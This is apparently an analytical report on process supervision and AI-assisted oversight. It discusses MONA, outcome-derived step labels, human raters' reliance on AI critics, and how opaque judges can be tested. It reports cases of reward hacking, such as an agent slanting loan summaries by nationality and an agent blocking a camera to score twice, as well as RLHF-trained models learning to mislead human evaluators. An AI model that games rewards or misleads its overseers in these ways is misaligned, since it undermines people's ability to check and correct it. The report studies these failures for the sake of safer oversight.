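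Mixed methods can keep the two standards separate. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* trains one model to give two separate scores, one for whether the current step is correct and one for how likely the solution is to succeed. An overseer could use these scores to find suspicious steps, such as those that look wrong but are likely to lead to success. Other developers use consensus filtering, which keeps a label only if different methods agree on it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that this makes automatic labels more reliable. Without it, they can be worse than both human labels and model judgments.

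*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares judges trained on continuations, on a model's criticism and on human judgments. The continuation-trained judge did best on average at picking the best of eight finished solutions, and the human-trained judge did worst. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step, the human-trained judge came first with the least data, the judge trained on a model's criticism came second, and the continuation-trained judge came last.

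This pattern is expected if continuation labels measure success. A judge can pick a solution by predicting success, but to find a mistake it needs some grasp of what makes a step wrong. A developer who chooses between judges by how well they pick answers may therefore choose the one that is worst at finding errors. Wang and colleagues reported that their judge beat one trained on human labels, but they too measured how well it picked answers. They suggested that the advantage came from their larger dataset and its better match to the models they were testing.

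### What results can reveal about steps

Developers could defend outcome-derived labels by arguing that step feedback adds little information beyond final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a version of this claim in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They compared a set of recorded attempts at a task that includes the reward for every step with a set that includes only the total. Researchers had generally thought that learning from totals could require exponentially more data.

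Their method for learning from totals is simple. A learner looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses the rule to fill in the missing step rewards and trains as if it had step feedback all along. For any policy, meaning any way of choosing steps, the error in its estimated total reward is at most about

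H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often the policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the recorded attempts.

Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, the recorded attempts chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy takes each of its steps twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so C is 2. But it follows its complete path 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often, and earlier analyses depended on that larger number.

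Errors in the step rewards could cancel out in the total, with one step's reward too high and the next too low. Jia and colleagues showed that little error can go undetected this way if many attempts pass through the same situation by different routes. Errors that varied before or after that situation would make the totals vary too, which the learner would detect.

That argument holds only if different attempts can reach the same situation. In the example, what the agent faces at step 11 must not depend on its first ten choices. Written reasoning doesn't meet this condition if the situation includes everything the model has written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model trains token by token, coverage of steps becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole paths. The saving then largely disappears in the setting where process supervision is most common. The proof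 also applies only to data that developers have collected in advance.

The assumption about rewards matters more for safety. The analysis assumes that the step rewards and the total come from the same true reward, so step feedback only gives more detail about a single standard. A loan officer who rejects a coded summary is applying a different standard, which the accuracy of decisions doesn't measure. The theorem is about how much data a learner needs, and it gives no reason to think that results could replace her objection.

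### Why an advantage can serve as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also asked which outcome-derived score developers should use. Let μ be some policy, such as Math-Shepherd's completer. Qᵘ(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and μ takes over afterwards. Vᵘ(s) is the total to expect if μ is already in charge at s. A soft continuation label estimates Qᵘ. The advantage is the difference between the two:

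Aᵘ(s, a) = Qᵘ(s, a) − Vᵘ(s)

An advantage measures how much better or worse a step is than letting μ choose. On average, it equals the step's reward plus the value of the next situation minus the value of the current one. Adding up an agent's advantages cancels the intermediate values, because each is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the agent's total reward minus Vᵘ at the start. The agent can't change that starting value, so maximising the sum of advantages also maximises total reward for any μ, even a poor one.

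Summing Q labels doesn't have this property. Suppose a problem can be solved by estimation, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, or by algebra, which always works if the second step is done well. The completer always starts with algebra and gets the second step wrong.

| | Estimation | Algebra done well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum of Q labels | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
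| Sum of advantages | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The Q labels count the expected reward from estimation twice, so an agent that maximises their sum chooses estimation even though it is the worse method. Jia and colleagues proved that such a mistake can reduce the agent's reward by at least a third of the maximum, and concluded that the common practice of using Q labels as rewards is theoretically unsound.

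The difference between the two labels matters only if training adds up the scores across steps. Vᵘ is the same for every action available in a situation, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores highest. With myopic training, where each step earns only its own score, both labels favour estimation as the first step. The agent improves on the completer's choices but doesn't find the best method.

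If a judge gives accurate advantages and training adds them up, the best policy is the one that outcome supervision would select, including any hacks. The judge gives feedback at every step, but the standard for that feedback comes entirely from the final result. This result about advantages is reassuring if one trusts the measured reward, but otherwise it confirms the objection to opaque judges in one important case.

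### A frozen model in place of the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that myopic training would make outcome-derived approval safe, although it might, since the agent gets no credit for its own later rewards. Their rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences excludes several automatic labelling methods, and they name Math-Shepherd's as one. They also tested what happens when approval breaks the rule.

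In the loan task, each summary went to a frozen decision-maker, a model that training no longer changed. This model accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. Training remained myopic. The arrangement seems sensible at first, because the agent can't set anything up for a future self that plays no part in the score.

The agent learned to hint at nationality anyway. It wrote more favourable summaries for some nationalities than for others. The frozen model was already more likely to accept applicants who were described favourably, so it didn't have to be taught a code. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application, the loan decision changed too. This didn't happen when approval came from a language model that rated the summary in advance.

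Compared with the arguments about perfect predictors, this experiment is more direct evidence that the source of approval matters, because the optimisation was equally short-sighted in both conditions. But it used a single two-step task in which the experimenters made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision, so it doesn't show how often real tasks offer such a shortcut. Many mathematics problems may have none, and continuation labels would then do little harm.

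### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues ranked six designs roughly from safest to least safe. In the designs they ranked as less safe, approval generally depends more on the outcome the agent achieves.

| How the overseer produces approval | What she learns about outcomes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | Nothing | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
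| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Nothing | She rejects good plans whose value she can't see |
| Asks a more powerful predictor for either forecast | Nothing directly | The predictor may foresee a successful hack without pointing it out |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality | The result of her own actions | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
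| Lets the agent finish in an accurate simulator | The simulated result of the agent's actions | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | The real result | Training has the same incentives as ordinary RL |

The frozen-model experiment illustrates the danger of having an overseer finish the task, using a frozen model as the overseer. The agent couldn't control the decision, but it could influence the model that made it. A slanted summary could influence a human officer in the same way, even if she decided in good faith.

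Math-Shepherd is similar to letting the agent finish the task in a simulator, except that a separate model, the completer, finishes it. For a self-contained mathematics problem, the simulation leaves nothing out, because the answer depends only on what the completer writes. Simulators for other tasks always omit something, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a small benefit because the agent then has no incentive to exploit the omitted features of the world.

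The ranking is a judgment, and Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to measure how much safety each design loses. The ranking is least certain for the powerful predictor, which can approve the same hacks as a simulator if it predicts only the measured reward.

### A learned judge that could recognise the hack

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* began to test designs of this kind by adding a learned judge to the box-pushing game. This pilot, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, hasn't been peer reviewed. In the original researchers' released data, an agent trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, while one trained with exact approval behaved as intended in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned judge, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

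In the other 88% or so of games, the agent achieved neither. Its average score was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 an agent would get for making 50 moves without pushing in a box. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The judge may have kept the agent safe, or it may have taught the agent too little for it to be able to hack.

The small training budget makes it hard to tell whether the agent would have become competent, started to hack, or both with longer training. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, and the original experiments used about 650 times as many. Most configurations also had only one run, so chance could account for some of the differences between them.

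The judge was unusually well informed. Its approval was the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of a hack, and both predictions came from simple statistical models trained on sampled games. The approval was therefore also learned from results, but someone had sorted those results by whether the designers would want them. The game's own reward doesn't depend on what the designers would want, and it is higher for the hack.

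Outcome-derived approval can therefore discourage a hack if whoever labels the outcomes recognises it. Suppose that after the agent blocks the camera, 10% of games end as intended, 70% end in the hack and 20% fail. With correct labels, the move gets an approval of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. If the overseer mistakes the hack for good work, the move gets 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, and training encourages the agent to block the camera. Overseers may well make this mistake, since MONA is meant for hacks they can't detect.

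### The case for showing overseers the results

Withholding results also has a drawback, because judging an answer in advance rewards flattery that the outcome would expose. Suppose a customer asks an AI shopping adviser whether a laptop has a certain port, and the adviser says yes because that is what the customer hopes to hear. The customer rates the answer highly if asked at once, but not if asked after the laptop arrives without the port.

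Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this observation. Before evaluators rate an AI adviser's response, they see a simulation of its consequences. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this feedback produced advisers that served users' interests significantly better than advisers trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. Liang and colleagues also found some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. They warn that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

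Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent. They worry about the effect of hindsight on multi-step hacks and cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect it to be safer to keep approving steps before their results are known and to deal with flattery by other means, such as giving the overseer better assistance.

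The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies examined different failures and used results differently. In the work by Liang and colleagues, evaluators looked at a simulated outcome and then judged for themselves. In the frozen-model experiment, the outcome became the score without anyone looking at it. Hindsight helps the laptop customer because the missing port is obvious once the laptop arrives. A loan officer who learns only that a decision was accurate sees nothing wrong, and she may think more highly of the slanted summary that led to it.

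The overseer would learn more from seeing how the same application fared with a different nationality. But someone has to think of that comparison, and once her ratings take results into account, training will favour hacks whose harm doesn't appear in the results she sees.

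## Whether the assistant gives people something they can check

An assistant could suggest that comparison. It could change the nationality on an application from Welsh to English, have the model write the summary again, and show the loan officer both versions. If the tone differs, she can see that nationality affected the summary. She can make the same change herself, so she needn't take the assistant's word for it.

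Another assistant might detect the same slant and return only a score of 0.12. A human can check the pair of summaries without trusting the assistant, but can't do that with a bare verdict like this score. Researchers who think humans can gain understanding through assistants have checkable evidence in mind, while those who compare AI approval to a good final score are mostly thinking of verdicts.

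### Four kinds of help

Suppose the shipping group's summary leaves out one subsidiary's guarantee of another's debts. An assistant might give the officer any of these:

- A bare verdict: a score of 0.2 for the summary.
- A persuasive explanation: three fluent paragraphs on why the summary understates the group's risks.
- A pointer to a specific flaw: the page of a subsidiary's accounts that records the guarantee.
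- A formal proof: a demonstration that the debts in the summary add up to the debts in all forty sets of accounts, with every line checked by a small program that the officer trusts.

| Help | What she can check | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Only the assistant's past record | The assistant's accuracy and its idea of a good summary |
| Explanation | Any claims she is able to look up | That the rest is true and leaves out nothing important |
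| Pointer | The flaw itself | That there are no worse flaws the assistant didn't mention |
| Formal proof | What the proof claims to establish | The checking program, and that the claim covers what she cares about |

If the assistant gives only a verdict, claim (a), that a human understands each step, no longer holds. Claim (b), that nothing rewards gaming the result, can still hold if the verdict isn't just a prediction of that result. Claim (c) holds in part, because the verdict still shows roughly where a fault is.

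An explanation seems to restore claim (a), but only does so if it is true and the officer can tell that it is. A pointer helps most with claim (c), and it lets her understand at least the fault it identifies. It also helps with claim (b), because she can penalise a hidden code once someone shows it to her. Pointers are less useful when the assistant finds nothing wrong, because "no faults found" is a verdict rather than a pointer.

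A formal proof rules out invalid steps, which is the strongest form of claim (c). But the proof in this case would succeed even with the guarantee missing, unless someone had defined a guarantee as a debt. Claim (d), that the system learns habits people endorse, depends on what the officer can recognise and reward. If the assistant gives her pointers, she can reward a model for avoiding faults she has seen, whereas if it gives her verdicts, the model learns whatever raises the score.

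### Help with finding faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques that pointed out flaws in summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't describe, so a critique can leave out a flaw the assistant could have mentioned.

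Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built a similar critic for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic made fewer false reports than it did alone, because a programmer can check whether a claimed bug is real and discard the report if it isn't. But they caught only about as many bugs as the critic did alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also note this limit in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

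Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried to make the work itself easier to check in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller one learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers rewarded the large model for solutions that the small one accepted, sometimes only if they were correct and sometimes only if they were wrong. People then checked the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they judged the solutions meant to help more accurately and those meant to deceive less accurately. Training against a weak checker can therefore make work clearer or more misleading, depending on what the developers reward.

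An assistant can help people by splitting work into parts, even when it can't find the fault itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, gave 30 programmers faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. An assistant divided each program into short functions and described what each was for. The programmers then spent a total of 177 hours trying to repair the programs.

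| Programmers | Programs fully repaired without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 19 non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| 11 experts | 56.7% | 90% |

Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts without them. They needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to repair programs well enough to pass 68% of the tests. Splitting helped very little on easy problems. In one case, the assistant turned a long condition into two named checks for special cases, and people quickly realised that a third was missing. A good split can therefore expose an omission, a kind of fault that random auditing of a question tree can't find.

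Wen and colleagues measured the usefulness of a split by how people got on with it. If q(t) is the share of tests that the programmer's current version passes after t minutes, the split's assistive value is the sum of q(t) over the session:

assistive value = ∫ q(t) dt

A version that passes half the tests for 20 minutes and all of them for the next 40 scores 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 50 out of 60. The assistant learned from examples of high-value and low-value splits. When people guessed which of two splits would be more useful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time, and GPT-4 did better. An assistant trained on people's first impressions of its help might therefore never have learned to give help that worked.

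However, every program in the test was faulty, so the study shows that splitting helps people repair mistakes, but not whether it would help them decide if a program contains one.

### When people copy the assistant's mistakes

Jain and colleagues studied that kind of decision by having raters judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below that of the raters.

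The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 people. Search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or rating, raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's rating was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and ratings raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. When two assistants argued for opposite ratings, in a simple form of debate, raters did no better or worse than unaided raters.

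The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to several people who could see the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, the quoted evidence no longer made a difference, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate.

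Two studies in 2026 looked for similar gains on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On the rest it rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

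Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller ones and giving people the ones the AI was unsure of. This helped with long reading passages and fact-finding, but not with detecting deception. The researchers suggest this was because the smaller questions were about what a conversation covered, while the raters needed to judge whether the AI in it was being deceptive. An assistant that chooses the questions can steer people away from the one that matters, even if it answers the others honestly.

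*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was safe. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a brief rationale. The table gives the accuracy of a vote among three raters, with the first row calculated from the other figures.

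| Questions | Raters alone | Raters shown candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (65.3% of questions) | about 76% | about 84% |
| AI wrong (34.7%) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The overall figure barely changed, but the raters became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On 12.7% of all 3,957 questions, the AI was wrong and the raters, working alone, were right. With the AI's help, that share fell to about 7%. The assisted raters were also less accurate overall than the AI alone. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

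On a set of questions about lying models, when the AI's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They hadn't seen the AI's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. The answer the AI ranked first may also have looked more plausible to them than the right one.

Some of the loss probably has other causes. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so differences between the groups may have contributed. The assistant also couldn't search the web on two sets of factual questions, while the AI it was compared with could, and on one of those sets the assistant's help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The pattern still agrees with the findings of Jain and colleagues, whose assistant could search.

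People who read the same critique may also stop making independent judgments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small pilot in which four reviewers rated a research paper after reading an AI's critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four raters are too few to establish much. But a lender that asks four officers to approve a summary wants four separate chances to notice a fault, and it may get little more than one if all four begin with the same assistant's account.

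### Explanations that persuade

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Training can make this worse by rewarding persuasiveness directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a team led by Jiaxin Wen studied models trained on human feedback. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people were more likely to accept their wrong answers. Given a few minutes to judge each answer, people accepted wrong ones 24.1 percentage points more often on questions about long passages and 18.3 points more often on programming problems.

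On the reading questions, the models learned to select or invent evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to try. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. If the officer's approval trains her assistant as well as the loan model, the assistant may learn in the same way to write explanations that she accepts.

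Such explanations may still be true. But if the assistant could have made a false explanation equally convincing, an officer's being convinced is little evidence that the explanation is true.

An AI's explanations can make its wrong answers more convincing even if it has no special skill at persuasion. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025, but people were better at judging which answers to accept when the answers came with sources they could check or contained inconsistencies they could notice. This fits the results of Jain and colleagues, in which quotations helped raters but the reasoning built on those quotations misled them.

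### A proof that no one can survey

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a long list of cases. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check them, which was more work than any mathematician could repeat by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. The computer's part of the four-color proof wasn't surveyable, so people's belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as in an experiment.

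An AI judge that returns only a score, such as 0.93, gives people no reasoning to check. Tymoczko imagined a similar case, in which a Martian mathematician called Simon publishes many brilliant proofs and then starts announcing results with a note that the proof is too long to print but he has checked it himself. Other Martians have learned to trust him, and eventually they accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer in a proof was much the same, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable.

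The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians need to survey a proof only to check it. On his view, surveyability isn't part of what makes something a proof, and a computer gives people another way to check. Proof assistants have since strengthened his case. In a language such as Lean, someone writes out a statement and its proof in full, and a small program tests each inference against fixed rules. The Martians had only Simon's word, but anyone can run this check, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

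OpenAI has used Lean to support its recent mathematical claims. Quartz (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company released solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs. In October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Readers of manuscripts without a Lean version still have to find such errors themselves.

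Where a Lean proof exists, people can be confident of the formal statement it proves, but they may not understand why it is true. Mathematicians at a meeting in London that month complained of AI papers that were almost impossible for people to follow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The independent group that advised OpenAI on the release sees publication as only a first step towards human understanding, Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company also says future releases will have better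 exposition.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a paper with Lean code as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and argues that one lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, told Hindustan Times that the code probably contains a valid solution. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs.

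In that case, the proof the computer checked isn't the one mathematicians are reading. They could know from the code that the result is correct and get an explanation from the paper, without any assurance that the explanation applies to that result. An officer would have the same problem if her assistant proved one thing about the accounts and described another in its covering note.

OpenAI has also claimed a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. The company is withholding the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, so for now no one else can check it.

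### When every step passes

Proofs of this length show how an argument can consist entirely of checkable steps and still be too much for anyone to check. Suppose a proof has 5,000 steps and a careful reader judges each one correctly 99.9% of the time. Her chance of getting through the whole proof without a mistake is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Several readers could divide the work, but someone would still have to check that they all understood the definitions the same way and that each part proved what the next part assumed. A proof checker can do all of this reliably because if every step follows from earlier ones, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions.

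Many properties that matter in supervising an AI system don't pass from the parts to the whole in this way. Suppose the loan model summarises each company's profits using one year's figures, choosing the best year for companies from favoured countries and the latest year for the others. An assistant could prove that every figure matches the accounts, and the officer could confirm any of them in a minute. The bias is in the choice of years, which she would see only by comparing many summaries. Every check will succeed until someone thinks of the problem and has an assistant check that all the summaries use the same year.

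Plans of action can have the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues accept that each step of a serious multi-step hack might be the option that looks best to humans, in which case having humans approve each one wouldn't stop the hack.

Even a perfect check of the whole leaves out part of what people mean by understanding. A mathematician who understands a proof knows which ideas it depends on and what would fail if an assumption changed. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can use the theorem but knows neither of these things. This may be tolerable for a theorem, because its meaning is fixed and it stays true. But a loan officer's approval applies to companies and markets that change, so she needs to know which facts her reasons depend on.

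### Approving without understanding

Lumbroso separates approval from comprehension by distinguishing two uses of an assistant's language. The cybernetic use steers someone towards an action, while the epistemic use conveys how things are in a way the listener can check. Neither is improper, but oversight fails when an apparent explanation serves only to obtain approval. An officer who has to click "approve" or "reject" can do so without understanding the summary at all.

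Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content. A quick approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, since the officer may think carefully about the recorded reasons and then reply with one word. To distinguish the two, he proposes recording, for every important choice, a condition that would have led to the opposite decision, in a form that someone else can test.

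An assistant might write: "I recommend approval because the subsidiaries' guarantees total less than $2 million. Above $10 million I would recommend rejection." The officer can look up the guarantees, and she can also test whether the assistant means what it wrote. Lumbroso's test has two parts:

1. Someone who took no part in the decision reads the record and predicts how the choice would change if a particular fact were different.
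2. The tester gives the same model the original task with that fact changed, without showing it the record, and compares its new choice with the prediction.

If the officer raises the guarantees to $12 million and the assistant still recommends approval, the reason it gave may not have affected its recommendation. If she changes only the nationality and the recommendation changes, the assistant may be relying on something it left out. Unstable behaviour or missing context could also explain either result, so Lumbroso treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A correct prediction shows that the record describes how the assistant chooses, but not that the facts in it are true.

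The proposal would let a human confirm some of the grounds for a verdict without following the model's internal workings, but it needs more evidence. Lumbroso hasn't run the test on any case. People and models can also fill in a form without giving the reasons it asks for. In all ten records Lumbroso examined from his own projects, the entry for what would reverse the decision instead gave the cost of reversing it.

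Software teams already face a practical version of the problem. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners who use AI to write code. One described the result as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't work out why they were written that way. Passing tests had established that the code worked, but anyone who wanted to change it also needed to know the reasons behind it.

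One practitioner wanted people to be able to diagnose the system and work out how it operates when necessary, using logs, diagrams and other tools, though he no longer expected them to follow every line. Another said the required level of understanding depended on the stakes. A prototype that a team will soon discard may need no line-by-line understanding, but he wanted someone to understand every statement before a team moves a live database to a new system.

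## Whether an opaque judge can be tested, and whether the test holds during training

People trust many instruments whose workings they can't explain, because someone has tested them on known cases. The loan officer could test her assistant the same way. She doesn't know why it scores one summary at 0.93 and another at 0.12, but she can have it score old summaries in which auditors have already found the faults, and count its mistakes.

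If a low count is reason enough to trust the assistant, she may not need to understand each step. But she needs the assistant for summaries whose faults nobody knows, and those faults may differ from the ones in the test. The loan model also changes as it trains on the assistant's scores, so a count from before training may not apply afterwards.

### Tests on cases where people know the answer

When a model can do a task that its overseers can't, they can't mark its work either, so it is hard to test whether their oversight method works. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, which researchers call sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the roles. The non-expert knows what they want but can't do the task or oversee the model without help. The model can do the task but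 may not do what the non-expert wants. The expert can evaluate the result reliably. The non-expert supervises the model using the method under test, and the researchers measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions after chatting with a language model that was often wrong, and they did better than the model alone or people without it. Later researchers found it hard to improve on a simple chat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies comparing people who consulted a model freely with people who got extra help. In the second study, the help included research guidelines written by a language model. The extra help brought no overall advantage in either study. Experts thought many of the guidelines were unhelpful, and some participants may not have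 tried very hard, so better help might still have worked.

Sandwiching needs an expert to judge the result. Using it for work beyond every expert's ability assumes that a method that brings novices closer to expert performance will also help experts exceed their own. But novices can consult books by people who understand the subject, an advantage that experts at the limits of a field lack. There is also little practical experience with such oversight protocols. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

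The officer can also plant errors. She takes a summary she knows is accurate, deletes the sentence about a subsidiary's guarantee, and sees whether the assistant gives it a lower score. She should also make some harmless changes, such as swapping two paragraphs, because an assistant that marked down every altered summary would pass the first test even if it couldn't tell errors from harmless edits.

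*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its automatic verifier by taking actions known to be correct, changing them in ways that either preserve or spoil their correctness, and checking whether the verifier can tell which are still correct. A good result supports trust in new cases only if a model's own errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones. A crude deletion may be much easier to notice than a fluent summary that a model has learned to slant.

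Step-error benchmarks such as ProcessBench avoid that weakness by using mistakes that models made on their own. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports results for two openly available reasoning models on two of ProcessBench's harder problem sets. The score, F1, is high only if a judge both finds the errors in flawed solutions and accepts the sound ones.

| Judge | What the researchers asked it for | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
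|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | One yes or no | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| QwQ-32B | The number of the bad step | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| QwQ-32B | A decision on every step | 40.1 | 36.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | One yes or no | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | The number of the bad step | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | A decision on every step | 73.3 | 71.4 |

Changing only the form of the request changed QwQ-32B's score by 25 points on one set and 32 on the other. It did worst when it had to decide on every step, which process supervision usually requires. A benchmark result therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a lender that rewrites the prompt needs to run the test again. Using the result for harder work also assumes that mistakes there resemble mistakes in competition mathematics. People could mark the wrong steps in ProcessBench because they could follow the solutions.

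Researchers can test part of that assumption by checking for easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning that a judge trained on easy problems also works on hard ones. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained step judges on only the easier problems in the MATH benchmark. These judges still helped to select better solutions to the hardest problems and to train models that solved more of them. If judging generalises this way, people might supervise only the problems they understand and let the judge apply their standards to harder ones.

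A more recent result supports this hope, although it concerns answers that are hard to check, not necessarily problems that are hard to solve. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with a fixed answer-checking program with models trained with a language model as judge. The program often fails when an answer is a complicated mathematical object, so training with it worked better on easy-to-check problems (a score of 39.63) than on hard-to-check ones (35.67). Training with the language model judge worked better on hard-to-check problems (43.41) than on easy-to-check ones (41.18), even though the judge had no reference answers for the hard-to-check problems.

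So a judge can be useful on problems where a simpler, more transparent check fails. But researchers can measure this gain only on test questions with known answers. They also need known answers to measure difficulty. *Process Reward Models That Think*, for example, sorts physics questions by how many of a model's 32 attempts at each were right. Extending the result to questions nobody can answer assumes that whatever makes a step good on easy problems also makes it good on those questions. The judge might have learned something that accompanies good steps only on problems people can solve.

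### A record of results, one level up

If the officer's assistant does well on all these tests, she trusts it because its verdicts have usually been right. That is evidence from results, though about the assistant rather than any particular summary or loan. She adopted process supervision to avoid inferring good work from good results, but she is now making that same inference about the assistant.

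She might get another AI to examine how the assistant reaches its verdicts. If she can't follow the second AI either, she needs a track record for that one too, and so on. She can stop when she reaches something she can check herself, or when she decides a record is good enough.

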